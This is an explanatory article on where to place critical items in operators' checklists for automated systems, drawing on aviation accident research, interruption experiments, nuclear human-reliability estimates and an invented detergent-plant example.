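# Where to Put Critical Checks in Operator Checklists for Supervising Automated Systems

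## Checklists, verification steps and how a check fails

A checklist is a written list of items that people work through in order, either to bring a system into a certain condition or to confirm that it is already in that condition. Pilots, nuclear control-room crews, plant operators and hospital staff all use them. Many checklists are for operators, who supervise an automated system and can intervene in it. Most items on an operator's list guard against delay or minor damage, but a few are critical, meaning that omitting one can by itself lead to an accident. Degani and Wiener report in *Cockpit Checklists* that pilots call these "killer items". The usual example is setting the wing flaps, because an airliner may not get enough lift to climb away if they are not set. The design of the list partly determines whether an operator carries out a critical check and whether the check catches anything.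 The relevant features are the item's place in the list, the number of items around it, the wording, and the marks that the operator makes along the way.

### Supervision, memory and alarms

An operator who supervises automation does little of the work by hand, and mainly sets the system up, starts it, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots monitor the aircraft's position, course and configuration, the status of its systems, and the other pilot's actions, according to *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010). They do this while working the controls, entering data and talking on the radio, which may lead them to think of monitoring as a secondary task. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of major airline accidents over twelve years that the board had attributed to crew error. In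 84 percent of those accidents, a pilot had monitored poorly or failed to speak up.

Ockerman and Pritchett (2000), in *A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance*, give several reasons why a checklist helps memory: a task may have more steps than anyone can remember, workers often face tasks they have never done before, and an interruption can make even a practised worker skip a step or lose the place. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes took a random sample of 1,299 reports from a voluntary US reporting system for aviation incidents and found memory failures by pilots in 75 of them, about 6 percent. This share of reports is a poor guide to how often pilots forget things in flight. They attribute the lapses to the way normal memory works in routine, well-learned tasks, not to a lack of expertise.

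A paper checklist cannot show the current state of the system. Ockerman and Pritchett stress that the worker remains responsible for assessing that state at every stage, from starting a step to confirming that it had its effect.

Many critical items have an alarm that reports their present state, but it often comes late. A takeoff warning sounds when the pilot advances the throttles, while a checklist can expose the same error at the gate. Alarms also fail. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists three airliners, in 1987, 1988 and 2008, whose crews tried to take off without flaps and whose warning systems did not sound. Even when an alarm works, an operator can misread it. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left the pressurization system in manual mode and missed the error in the preflight procedure and on two checklists.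 They then apparently mistook the cabin-altitude warning for a takeoff warning, kept climbing and passed out, and all 121 people aboard died.

Airlines have disagreed about how much alarms can replace checklist items. Boeing's policy for the 757 was to leave out anything that the aircraft's alerting system would announce, but some airlines did not trust the alerts enough to do this. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) found that one 757 operator had 13 items between engine start and takeoff, while another had 50.

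### A ten-item example

An invented plant shows how the parts of a checklist fit together. An automated system pumps a caustic liquid from a supply tank into a dosing tank, and from there meters it into batches of detergent. Before putting the system into service, the operator goes through this list:

1. Supply tank level: above 50 percent
2. Supply valve: open
3. Strainer: clean
4. Sample line: clear
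5. Dosing tank outlet valve: open
6. Standby pump: available
7. High-level shutdown: enabled
8. Transfer pump: in automatic
9. Dose rate: equal to the figure on the batch sheet
10. Data recorder: running

Every item is a verification step, in which the operator confirms a state and does not change it. Only item 7, which confirms that the high-level shutdown is enabled, is critical. The shutdown stops the transfer pump when the dosing tank is full. Technicians disable it when they test the level switch, and sooner or later one of them forgets to enable it again. A real plant would probably have a second device to stop the pump, but the plant in this example has none, so if the operator starts the transfer with the shutdown disabled, caustic liquid overflows. A mistake on any of the other nine items causes a delay or the loss of a batch. Item 7 is seventh only because the checklist follows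 the liquid through the plant and then moves to the control panel.

Two devices can strengthen such a list. Check-off means marking each item on completion, with a pen, a slider or a key press, which also keeps the operator's place. A hold point is a point in a procedure that nobody may pass until a named check is complete. The plant could have a rule, for instance, that no one starts the transfer pump until a supervisor has signed for item 7. (In Degani and Wiener's 1990 report "hold-point" has another meaning, the spot where an interruption stopped the crew.)

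### Two ways to run a list

With a do-list, one pilot reads out an item, the other sets the control and announces its new position, and the first reads the next item. With a challenge-response checklist, the pilots first configure the aircraft from memory, usually in a fixed sweep across the panels known as a flow. Then one of them reads an item aloud (the challenge), both look at the control or instrument, and the other states what it shows (the response). At the detergent plant, an operator with a do-list would read "high-level shutdown" and then turn the switch. With a challenge-response checklist, the operator would already have turned the switch and would now check its position.

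Most airlines use challenge-response for normal operations. Turner and Huntley (1991), in *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals*, reviewed material from fifteen US carriers and found one that told crews to use normal checklists as "work" lists, not "done" lists. Do-lists are more common in emergencies, when crews face procedures they rarely practise.

Degani and Wiener describe two redundancies that make challenge-response attractive. Set-up redundancy comes from doing the work first and verifying it afterwards, so an error survives only if the crew misses the item twice. Mutual redundancy comes from having two people who can each catch the other's mistakes. A do-list has no set-up redundancy, so an item that the crew skips after an interruption can easily go unnoticed.

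Crews can lose either redundancy without visibly departing from the procedure. When a list is long, pilots tend to save time by skipping the set-up and throwing the switches as they read, which turns a challenge-response checklist into a do-list. Dismukes and Berman recorded this 48 times on 60 airline flights, more than any other departure from checklist procedure, and the crews corrected only one instance. Skipping the set-up is especially harmful when it includes items that the list omits. At one airline, the set-up before arrival included a scan of the flight instruments for failure flags but the checklist did not, so a pilot who went straight to the list never made the scan. Crews also lose set-up redundancy when a pilot answers from memory, because the response only repeats what he believes he did a few minutes earlier.

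Mutual redundancy fails when the pilot reading the items keeps his eyes on the card instead of checking the other pilot's responses. Degani and Wiener saw this in some of the cockpits they observed. Some airlines had removed the redundancy by design, letting one pilot both read and answer certain lists. In 1983 a first officer at Republic Airlines was running the climb checklist alone, broke off for a flap command and a radio call, and apparently left the centre-tank fuel pumps off. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet with plenty of fuel in the centre tank. The crew restarted them at about 12,000 feet.

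Two people may not provide two independent checks, even if both are attentive. Independent verification, in the strict sense, means that a second person checks without relying on the first person's result. For example, a supervisor verifies a switch independently by walking to the panel and reading it, not by signing after hearing "enabled". An operator working a night shift alone has no mutual redundancy and can rely only on set-up redundancy.

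### Three ways for a check to fail

Suppose the overflow happens even though the checklist was in the control room. The check on the shutdown, item 7, could have failed in three ways. First, the operator may never have run the list, or may have stopped at item 5 to deal with something else and started the system without coming back. Second, the telephone may have rung after item 6, and the operator may have resumed at item 8. Third, the operator may have read item 7 and ticked it without looking at the switch. The first two failures are omissions, because nobody performed the step. The third is an empty check, in which the operator answers or ticks the item without looking at the thing itself.

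**The checklist is never started or never finished.** Someone has to remember to start a checklist. Degani and Wiener found that pilots relied on personal cues, such as the closing of the passenger doors or the arrival at the runway, which a busy pilot can miss. Turner and Huntley examined 21 accidents and incidents from the mid-1980s in which investigators suspected a misused or defective checklist. In five of them, the crew had not used the checklist at all. The problem persists with newer equipment. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, a column published by the Flight Safety Foundation, describes Boeing 777s that rolled onto the runway with flaps retracted, sometimes with the "After Start" checklist still on the screen because nobody had called up the next one. An unfinished paper checklist is also hard to notice, because the card looks the same as a finished one. Many airlines therefore require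 a completion call, a spoken statement that the list is complete, but pilots in Degani and Wiener's study sometimes mumbled it or left it out.

**One item is skipped.** The usual causes are interruption and deferral. Of 195 pilot reports about checklists that Turner and Huntley sorted, 113 involved an interruption or distraction, though that figure includes cases in which the checklist distracted the crew from flying. In a case of deferral, a crew at Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel truck had come, went on with the rest of the list, and discovered about ten minutes after takeoff that nobody had fuelled the aircraft. The crew must remember to return to a deferred item without a prompt, and Barshi calls this kind of memory fragile.

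**The operator answers without looking.** Dismukes and Berman observed a captain who answered "On" to an item about an air supply that was off. He may have looked and seen what he expected to see, as people sometimes do. Barshi attributes the habit to practice, which makes the exchange of challenge and response so automatic that people stop thinking about what the words mean. A related habit with automated equipment is automation bias, the tendency to accept the system's output instead of checking for oneself.

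Dismukes and Berman's observations give some idea of how often such things happen in normal operations. Berman sat in the cockpit on all 60 flights and recorded 194 departures from checklist procedure, which fall into six types:

| What the crew did | Instances | Bearing on the three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the set-up and used the list as a do-list | 48 | Set-up redundancy lost |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 | Empty check |
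| Left out an item or part of one, misworded the answer, or gave no completion call | 42 | Partly skipped items |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | Invites interruption |
| Worked from memory | 17 | Opens the way to skipped items and empty checks |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | List never run |

One observer judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so the figure for empty checks could be too high or too low. The error rate per opportunity was probably well under one percent. A high count does not by itself mean high danger. In 10 of the 13 cases in which a pilot failed to call for a list, the other pilot suggested it, whereas crews corrected only 14 percent of checklist departures overall.

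A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for the others. Check-off marks help an operator who has lost their place in the list, but not one who never takes out the card, and ticking an item that nobody looked at leaves a false record for the next shift. A reminder to begin the list does not ensure that the operator looks at each switch. A hold point can stop an operator who forgot the list, provided that whoever signs it actually does the check.

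### How the research began

Airlines had used checklists for decades before researchers took much interest in their design. In 1969, after a Boeing 707 crashed on a takeoff without flaps, the NTSB recommended that airlines review their checklists to make sure crews got a reminder of every critical item immediately before takeoff. Little research followed until the crash of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 at Detroit in August 1987, another takeoff without flaps. One of the seven recommendations in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist makes its users perform better.

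Earl Wiener told the board's hearing that he knew of no human factors research on how to design a checklist. He and Asaf Degani then searched US and Western European databases and found none either. In their 1990 report, they limit this claim to checklists in current use, because experiments with computer-displayed checklists had appeared in 1980 and 1982. Some related work also existed on nuclear plants, and both of their papers cite a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttman with estimates of checklist errors there.

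Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews at one airline on 72 flights, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports. They said the study was not meant to produce statistical estimates. Turner and Huntley, working for the FAA in direct response to the recommendation, used accident summaries, manuals, a pilot survey and cockpit observation. Neither team compared versions of a checklist in a test, so their guidelines are design advice drawn from observation, and the NTSB's question about performance remained unanswered. Degani and Wiener wanted critical items at the start of a list, while Turner and Huntley wanted items such as landing gear and flaps to be the last ones checked before takeoff and landing.

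## Where in the list a critical check should stand

An operator is more likely to reach a check at the start of a list than one at the end, but an early check leaves more time for someone to undo what the operator confirmed. Degani and Wiener worried mainly that crews would never reach a critical check, so they disagreed with Turner and Huntley, who wanted flaps and landing gear checked last.

### The case for going first

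Degani and Wiener based their advice on interviews, accident reports and about 140 hours of observing 42 airline crews. The observers did not tell the crews what they were looking for and took no notes on board. This kind of study is useful for finding ways a checklist can go wrong, but it gives little idea of how often each one happens.

The order of the items on a paper checklist is the crew's only clue to how far they have got. The aircraft's systems determine some of that order. Checking hydraulic pressure isn't useful until the hydraulic pumps are running, and the items around engine start can hardly be rearranged. Altimeters, brakes and lights depend much less on earlier items, so the designer can choose where they go. One sensible choice is to follow the path pilots take across the panels when they set up the aircraft. Each item then has a place on the panel as well as on the card,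 which Degani and Wiener think makes it harder to skip. The designer can also place items to fit the work of people outside the cockpit, such as fuellers and gate agents, who have to finish before the crew can answer certain items.

Degani and Wiener conclude that the most critical items should be as close as possible to the beginning of a checklist. In a well-managed crew, whoever calls for the list waits until little else is going on. For the taxi checklist, this usually means waiting until the aircraft is clear of obstacles on the ramp, its systems are working and the crew knows the taxi route. The first item therefore comes at a quiet moment, but with every later item there is another chance that a radio call, the cabin crew or the other pilot could interrupt. They say that putting critical items first should usually take priority over matching the layout of the panels or the timing of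 activities outside the cockpit.

They give no figures for the risk of interruption, so this example uses an invented one. If the crew had a 2 percent chance of being interrupted between any item and the next, their chance of reaching item $n$ undisturbed would be $0.98^{n-1}$, or 98 percent for item 2 and about 68 percent for item 20. At the detergent plant, the high-level shutdown is item 7, so the operator would reach it undisturbed about 89 percent of the time. If the shutdown were item 1, no interruption within the list could come before it.

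Real interruptions do not arrive at a steady rate. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2001) reports observations of pilots preparing for departure on scheduled airline flights, where many different events drew them away from their prescribed work. Barshi notes in his column for the Flight Safety Foundation that speech is particularly hard to ignore, and he describes any checklist of two or more items as an invitation to interrupt.

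A bigger weakness of putting the critical check first is the assumption that the crew starts the list at a quiet moment. Some of the crews that Dismukes and Berman observed did not. A crew that starts the list during a disturbance may pay more attention to a later item than to the first, so the advice works best for crews that already choose a quiet moment to start.

### Abandoned lists and lost places

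After most interruptions, such as a radio call, the crew resumes the checklist. Placing a critical item early protects it if the crew never returns to the list, but helps much less if they resume at the wrong item.

Two more invented figures show the difference. Suppose that after one interruption in ten the operator abandons the list, and that after another one in ten the operator resumes but skips the next item. In the other eight cases the operator picks up at the right place. With the same 2 percent chance of interruption between items, the chances of missing a critical item are as follows:

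| Position of the critical item | Reached with no interruption | Missed because the operator abandoned the list | Missed because the operator skipped it on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 89% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 83% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 68% | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The more items come before a critical check, the more likely the operator is to abandon the list before reaching it. An operator who resumes an interrupted list can skip the critical check only if the interruption came immediately before it, which is as likely after item 1 as after item 19. Moving the check from twentieth place to second therefore removes nearly all of the risk from abandoned lists but none of the risk from skips. Putting it first avoids both risks, but a designer can protect only one check this way.

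The first officer of a Republic Airlines MD-82 seems to have missed the fuel-pump item in 1983 because he lost his place in the climb checklist. He was new to the aircraft and thought the captain wanted to make a turn with the flaps still extended. He planned to read the checklist as far as the hydraulic pumps, which the crew needed for retracting the flaps, and wait there for the captain's command. The command came sooner than he expected, just after he had finished the ignition item, and a radio call followed. He then continued the list as he had planned, perhaps resuming at the hydraulic pumps, where he had meant to stop, instead of at the ignition item, where he had actually stopped.

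In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) measured this kind of error in the laboratory. They had 300 students work repeatedly through seven steps in the order of the letters in the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the student chose between two answers about the characters on a screen. On the U step, for example, the student decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, and on the R step whether it was red or yellow. Each step used different keys, so each key press showed which step the student believed was next. Every six steps on average, the student had to type a few characters into a box and then resume the sequence where they had left off.

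Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. On the step immediately after this interruption, students made sequence errors 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent on the next four steps. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the main task, and the error rates were 4.3 and 2.0 percent. Whether the students typed letters or digits made no difference. The interruptions made students more likely to lose their place, but no worse at answering a step once they had chosen the right one.

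They also hardly slowed down. They took about 3.0 seconds over the next step after the longer interruptions, instead of 2.7, and showed no detectable delay after the shorter ones. This is worrying for checklists, because an operator who has lost their place without noticing has no reason to go back and look. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step primes the memory of the next, and that even a brief switch of attention stops this priming.

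The experiment gives little evidence that a demanding check is harder to skip. Students were slower and less accurate on the N step, where they judged whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet, than on the R step, where they only named a colour. Yet they made about as many sequence errors on N as on R. They made more sequence errors in the middle of the word than at either end. This would favour putting a critical check last as much as putting it first, but it may have more to do with people treating a word as a unit than with lists in general.

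After an interruption, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, although with the shorter interruptions this difference could have been due to chance. During uninterrupted work, skipping was more common than repeating. Repeating a verification step takes only a few seconds, but repeating a step that changes something, such as adding a chemical, can be dangerous. Skipping is the error that matters for a critical check, and the students sometimes skipped steps even when nothing interrupted them.

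The error rates do not transfer to a control room. Altmann and colleagues designed the task to generate errors because people make so few in ordinary routines, and they asked students who scored above 90 percent to go faster. The rates also varied widely between students. With the longer interruptions, some made no sequence errors, while others made them on as many as 18 percent of steps. The task does resemble working from an unmarked paper checklist in that a sheet beside the screen gave the rules for every step, but nothing showed students which step they had done last.

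Cockpit interruptions often last much longer than four seconds. *Checklist interruption and resumption*, a linguistic study of 14 crews in a full-mission simulation, found that the length of interruptions mattered, but not their number. Longer interruptions also did more harm in the UNRAVEL task, though Altmann and colleagues tested the two lengths in separate experiments with different students.

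### Steps that remain after the goal

A critical check in last place may be missed because people sometimes leave out a step that remains after they have achieved their main goal. Byrne and Bovair (1997) studied these omissions, called postcompletion errors, in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*. A typical example is the customer who takes the cash from a teller machine and leaves the card behind. Many machines now have customers swipe the card instead, so there is no card to collect once they have the money.

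*Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* describes a computer simulation of how people keep their place in a task. The simulation reproduced Byrne and Bovair's experimental finding that postcompletion errors depend on the combination of how much people have to remember and how much they can hold in mind. It also reproduced a 30 percent effect of interruptions on these errors in a simulated stock-trading task. Both results were already known, so the simulation shows that the theory is workable but adds no new evidence about operators.

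In 2002, the psychologist James Reason listed features of a step that make people likely to omit it. They include coming near the end of a task, having no prompt from the step before, and involving something out of sight. Removing the last page of an original from a photocopier has all three features, since the page is still under the lid after the final copy has come out. The *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which covers safety checklists in clinics, classes omissions as failures in work that people do on autopilot, and says that most errors in medicine are failures of this kind.

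At the detergent plant, item 7 guards against a fault that starts as a postcompletion error. The technician came to test the level switch, and once it passes, they may forget to enable the shutdown again. The plant could make this less likely by having the technician record the test result only after enabling the shutdown, so that the job does not feel finished too soon.

By the same reasoning, a critical check on an operator's own list should come before the point at which the operator feels ready to go. In a cockpit, that point might be the takeoff clearance, which can arrive while the crew still has items to read.

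### No trial with operators

No published trial appears to have moved a critical item within an operator's checklist and measured how often operators missed it. Part of the reason may be that such a trial would need many observations. Suppose operators miss an item in 1 percent of runs, and moving it earlier halves that rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 4,700 runs with each version of the list to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. A large airline completes that many checklists quickly, but someone would have to observe each one.

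A simulator trial could be smaller if the experimenters interrupted crews on purpose to raise the error rate. It would also need to record whether crews abandoned the list after an interruption or resumed at the wrong item. Degani and Wiener's argument depends heavily on how often crews do one rather than the other. If crews nearly always return to an interrupted list, moving a critical item from the middle to near the top helps very little.

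Accident records cannot establish where in a checklist a critical item should stand. Dismukes and Berman (2008) count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 whose main cause was crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and did not catch the omission with the associated checklist. These accidents are a good reason to care about critical items, but the count does not show whether moving the items within the checklist would have prevented any of the five.

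### Items that the crew cannot answer yet

Critical items cannot always go first, as the fuel check illustrates. The crew at Denver that took off without fuelling had deferred the fuel item because the truck had not arrived. According to the incident report, the fuel was not yet on board at the end of the preflight checklist in about 75 percent of that airline's departures from Denver. If other crews also deferred the item, they were relying on memory to return to a critical check on most of those departures.

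Moving fuel to the top of the preflight checklist would have made this worse, because the truck would have been even less likely to have arrived by then. It would be better to follow Degani and Wiener's guideline on outside activities and put the item where the crew normally has the answer. The designer could still apply their rule that criticality takes precedence within the right list, by putting the fuel item at the top of the first checklist the crew runs after fuelling.

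Sometimes the crew will still reach an item too early, for instance when the truck is late. They can stop and wait, or they can go on and remember to come back to the item later. Waiting delays them at the gate but keeps the list in order. Going on is risky because the crew may be much busier by the time they can answer the item.

### Early checks that go stale

In 1969 the NTSB recommended a reminder of all critical items "immediately prior to takeoff". This timing makes sense because a crew may set the flaps correctly at the gate and then need a different setting because controllers have changed the runway or new weight figures have come in. Degani and Wiener mention both possibilities, which apply to stabilizer trim as well as flaps.

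Other people can also leave equipment in the wrong state, and a check cannot catch a change made after it. Degani and Wiener read incident reports in which some mechanics had pulled a circuit breaker and forgotten to push it back, and others had unintentionally disabled an automated warning system.

Even so, Degani and Wiener argue against leaving critical checks until the runway. They borrow the idea of coupling from the study of industrial accidents. Two activities are tightly coupled when there is so little slack between them that a delay in one immediately disturbs the other. A checklist by itself has plenty of slack because the crew can stop and resume it, but several airlines had removed that slack by having crews run the takeoff checklist on the runway or just before entering it. At that point the pilots are also listening to the controllers, judging the distance of aircraft on final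 approach, monitoring the engines and preparing themselves for takeoff.

Degani and Wiener want crews to finish critical checklists, such as the taxi checklist, early in the ground phase, while there is still time to correct anything they find wrong. In one incident, a captain began the takeoff although the flight engineer was behind with his work, and the crew finished the before-takeoff checklist 10 knots below V1, a critical speed during the takeoff run. The pilot who reported this thought a 30-second wait would have let the engineer do his job properly.

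The 1987 crash of Northwest Flight 255 at Detroit does not settle the disagreement. The NTSB found that the crew had not used the taxi checklist, which was supposed to ensure that they had extended the flaps. The takeoff warning system also failed to alert them, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Moving the flap item up or down a checklist that the crew did not run would have made no difference. A second flap check on a later list might have helped, but only if the crew had run that list. Moving the item would not have helped on Delta Flight 1141 the following year either, because the crew did go through it and gave the correct response even though the flaps were not set.

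Crews were still failing to set the flaps properly for takeoff forty years after the NTSB had asked for a reminder. *The Perils of Multitasking* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2009) quotes a pilot whose aircraft lifted off sluggishly and gave a stall warning at 100 to 150 feet. The first officer noticed that the flaps were up and extended them. The crew later found that the circuit breaker for the takeoff warning horn had popped. The seminar presentation *The Hidden Complexity of Cockpit Operations* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2009) counted 55 reports since 2000 in which pilots said they had made this error. The reports are voluntary, so the actual number of cases is unknown.

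The best time to check an item depends on what can happen to it afterwards. Checking a control early carries little risk if nobody has a reason to touch it once the crew has set it. An early check alone is not enough for flaps and trim, because late information can make a correct setting wrong, or for any control that someone outside the crew may change.

### Checking the same item twice

As a compromise, Degani and Wiener recommend repeating a very small number of critical items, such as flaps and trim, on the ground-phase checklists if the crew might have to reset them. The early check gives the crew time to correct a mistake, and the later one confirms the setting they will actually use. The crew also does not have to delay the early check while waiting for new information.

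Only a few airlines had tried repeating checklist items, and Degani and Wiener warn that pilots may take an item less seriously if they check it several times before takeoff. Each repeat also makes the list longer, which causes other problems. Degani and Wiener acknowledge that they recommend both short lists and repeated items, and they leave it to the designer to balance the two for each aircraft and airline.

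The second check is also less useful because it isn't independent of the first. If it were, a crew that misses an item once in 100 flights would miss it on both checks only once in 10,000. But the same people do both checks during the same departure. A crew too rushed to run the taxi checklist properly will probably hurry the next one too, and a pilot who remembers answering "flaps" ten minutes ago may not look again. The repeat is most useful when the setting could have changed in the meantime, because then the crew has a reason to look.

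Several pilots whom Degani and Wiener interviewed had added a repeat of their own, going through a personal list from memory just before takeoff in case they had done the official checklist badly. This may catch an error when the crew is not rushed, but it depends on having spare time, not being interrupted and remembering every item, so it is likely to fail under the same conditions as the official checklist.

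At the detergent plant, the operator could start the list at the control panel instead of finishing there. The high-level shutdown would then be item 1, ahead of the other panel items, and the list would still follow the layout of the plant. If the walk past the tanks and valves takes twenty minutes, a technician might disable the shutdown in that time, so the operator should check it again on returning to the panel, as the eleventh and last item. The other nine items aren't critical and need no repeat. The second check must come before the operator starts the transfer, because once the liquid is flowing the operator has reached the goal and may not think of the list again.

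## List length, grouping and check-off marks

Checking the high-level shutdown twice lengthens the detergent plant's checklist from ten items to eleven. This triples the estimated chance that the operator omits any given item, according to a set of estimates that nuclear risk analysts have used since 1983, which have one category for lists of up to ten items and another for longer lists.

### Estimates from nuclear plants

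The estimates come from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It is for analysts who calculate the risk of an accident at a plant and need a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given step. According to Bell and Holroyd's *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (2009), the analyst breaks a job into small elements and looks up a probability for each one. The analyst then adjusts the probabilities for conditions such as stress and for the effect of one element on the next, draws the job as a branching tree, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in failure.

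The handbook's Table 20-7 gives the chances that a person who has a written procedure will omit a given item. The last column below uses the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ to convert each chance, $p$, into the chance of omitting at least one item from a list of $n$. The formula assumes that one omission does not make another more likely.

| How the operator uses the procedure | Items in the list | Chance of omitting a given item | Chance of at least one omission |
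|---|---|---|---|
| Uses check-off correctly | 10 | 0.001 | 1.0% |
| Uses check-off correctly | 30 | 0.003 | 8.6% |
| Has no check-off, or uses it incorrectly | 10 | 0.003 | 3.0% |
| Has no check-off, or uses it incorrectly | 30 | 0.01 | 26% |
| Does not use the written procedure | 10 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Does not use the written procedure | 30 | 0.05 | 79% |

By these estimates, checking off items and keeping the list to ten items each reduce omissions by a factor of about three. Using the written procedure at all reduces them more than either.

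Long lists are less of a problem than the last column suggests, because most items on a list are not critical. For a critical item, the chance of omitting that item matters more, and within each length category that chance does not depend on the number of items. The two airlines' Boeing 757 lists, with 13 and 50 items, both count as long, so the table would give the flap item the same chance of omission on each, although a crew using the 50-item list would be more likely to omit something.

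Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, apply the table to an example emergency procedure for a small leak of reactor coolant. The procedure has more than ten steps and no check-off, so they give each omission a probability of 0.01. They analyse fewer than ten of the steps, but they count the whole procedure because the operator has to work through all of it.

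They also give every step the same chance of omission, whatever the task. Watching the coolant pressure and throttling the injection valves both get 0.01. They therefore make no allowance for an item that every operator knows is important. The same analysis puts the chance of misreading a digital display at 0.001, so an operator using this procedure is ten times as likely to omit a step as to misread the display after reaching it.

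### Where the figures came from

Bell and Swain explain that most of the handbook's probabilities are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that involve similar behaviour. The figures for short and long lists did not come from counting omissions in control rooms. The draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) lists the kinds of sources used, which range from simulators and military records to laboratory experiments with artificial tasks and expert opinion. Swain and Guttmann thought the results good enough for judging the relative merits of different procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

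Each omission figure for a procedure in use has a wide range. The error factor is 3, so the analyst divides and multiplies the figure by three to get the lower and upper bounds. An item on a short list with check-off has a range of about 0.0003 to 0.003, and an item on a long list has a range of 0.001 to 0.009. The upper bound for the short list equals the central estimate for the long one. The bounds are based on judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

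With correct check-off, a ten-item list has a 1.0 percent chance of at least one omission, while an eleven-item list has a 3.3 percent chance. This jump comes from sorting lists into two categories by length, and a real operator's performance presumably changes much more gradually. The detergent plant should therefore not drop the repeated check of the shutdown just to stay at ten items, and a designer should not combine two items on one line to get under the limit.

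The figures describe experienced staff under normal conditions. Bell and Swain's assumptions include at least six months in the job, stress that does not harm performance, and administrative control that is about average for the industry. Analysts have to adjust the figures for emergencies or poorly supervised plants.

Some evidence supports the method as a whole. Bell and Holroyd cite a 1997 study in which Kirwan and colleagues tested it against two other methods and found all three reasonably accurate. This supports the general size of the estimates, but it does not establish that short lists are three times as safe as long ones. Bell and Holroyd also report a common criticism that methods from this period neglect the context of the work and the organization around it. This is a weakness for checklists, since the same thirty items may be easy to finish on a quiet night and hard to finish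 during a shift change.

### What simulator records add

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute set up the Human Reliability data Extraction (HuREX) project to count errors in nuclear simulators. *HuREX* (2018), an NRC workshop presentation, describes the project's aims as developing a framework for collecting such data and calculating error probabilities from them. The researchers calculate these probabilities by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make them. One of the project's databases drew on 223 training records from a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a real control room.

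In one set of HuREX results, crews omitted about 1.5 percent of single control actions, such as turning a switch, and made other errors, such as choosing the wrong control, in only about 0.3 percent. Omissions were more common, at about 4.8 percent, when one crew member had to instruct another to operate equipment.

The 1.5 percent figure is close to the handbook's 0.01 for a long procedure without check-off, and within its range of 0.003 to 0.03. The comparison is rough because a control action in a simulator is not equivalent to an item in a written procedure. HuREX also sorts these errors by task type, not by list length or check-off use. Its results suggest that trained crews omit steps more often than the handbook's most favourable figure implies, but they do not show whether shorter lists or check-off marks would prevent these omissions.

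Evidence from hospitals is even less direct. *Safety Minute*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, summarizes an Israeli study in which 632 nurses and doctors rated the detail of their safety procedures. The researchers compared the ratings with each unit's yearly number of treatment errors that harmed patients, and found more errors where procedures were highly complex. Complex procedures may cause errors, or units with difficult patients may have both more complex procedures and more errors. Complexity also differs from length, since a long list can consist entirely of simple items.

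### Cutting a long list into three

A designer who trusts the handbook's table might split a 30-item list into three lists of ten. If the probability of omitting each item then fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the chance of omitting at least one of the 30 items would fall from 8.6 percent to 3.0 percent.

The handbook's lower figure is for short lists, and it may not hold for a long list split into shorter sheets. Bell and Swain kept the long-list figure for a handful of steps from a longer procedure. An operator who works straight through three ten-item sheets is still doing thirty items in a row. The lower figure is more plausible if there is a real break between sheets, for instance if the operator does the first before starting the pumps and the second after they have warmed up. But after a break, the operator may forget the next sheet.

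That chance does not have to be large to cancel the benefit. Let $f$ be the extra chance that the operator forgets a ten-item list, compared with the chance of forgetting the original list of thirty. The chance of missing a given item on the shorter list is then

$$f + (1-f)\times 0.001,$$

which reaches 0.003 when $f$ is about 0.002. If the operator forgets the shorter list just once more in every 500 runs than the original list, its items are no better off than before. Any more forgetting than that leaves them worse off.

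The chance of at least one omission hides this problem because forgetting a whole list counts as one event, even though the operator misses ten items. If the probability of forgetting each of the three lists rose by 0.002, the chance of at least one omission would still be only about 3.5 percent, far below the original 8.6 percent. A designer who wants to protect a critical item should therefore calculate the chance of missing that item, not the chance of missing any item.

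The critical item therefore belongs on the sheet the operator is least likely to forget. This is often the sheet that starts the job, but it could also be a later sheet with a cue that is hard to miss, such as a card fixed over the start button.

### Groups within one list

A designer can also group items within a single list. Degani and Wiener recommend breaking long checklists into smaller groups that match the cockpit's systems and functions. Psychologists call this chunking, and it helps because people remember several related items more easily as one unit. The two obvious groups in the detergent plant's list are the items out among the tanks and pumps and the items on the control panel.

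Bell and Swain assume that operators treat related steps as a unit and forget them together. In their example, one step tells the operator to throttle four injection valves whose controls are close together. They assign a single probability of omission to all four valves as a group, because an operator who remembers one will go on to the others.

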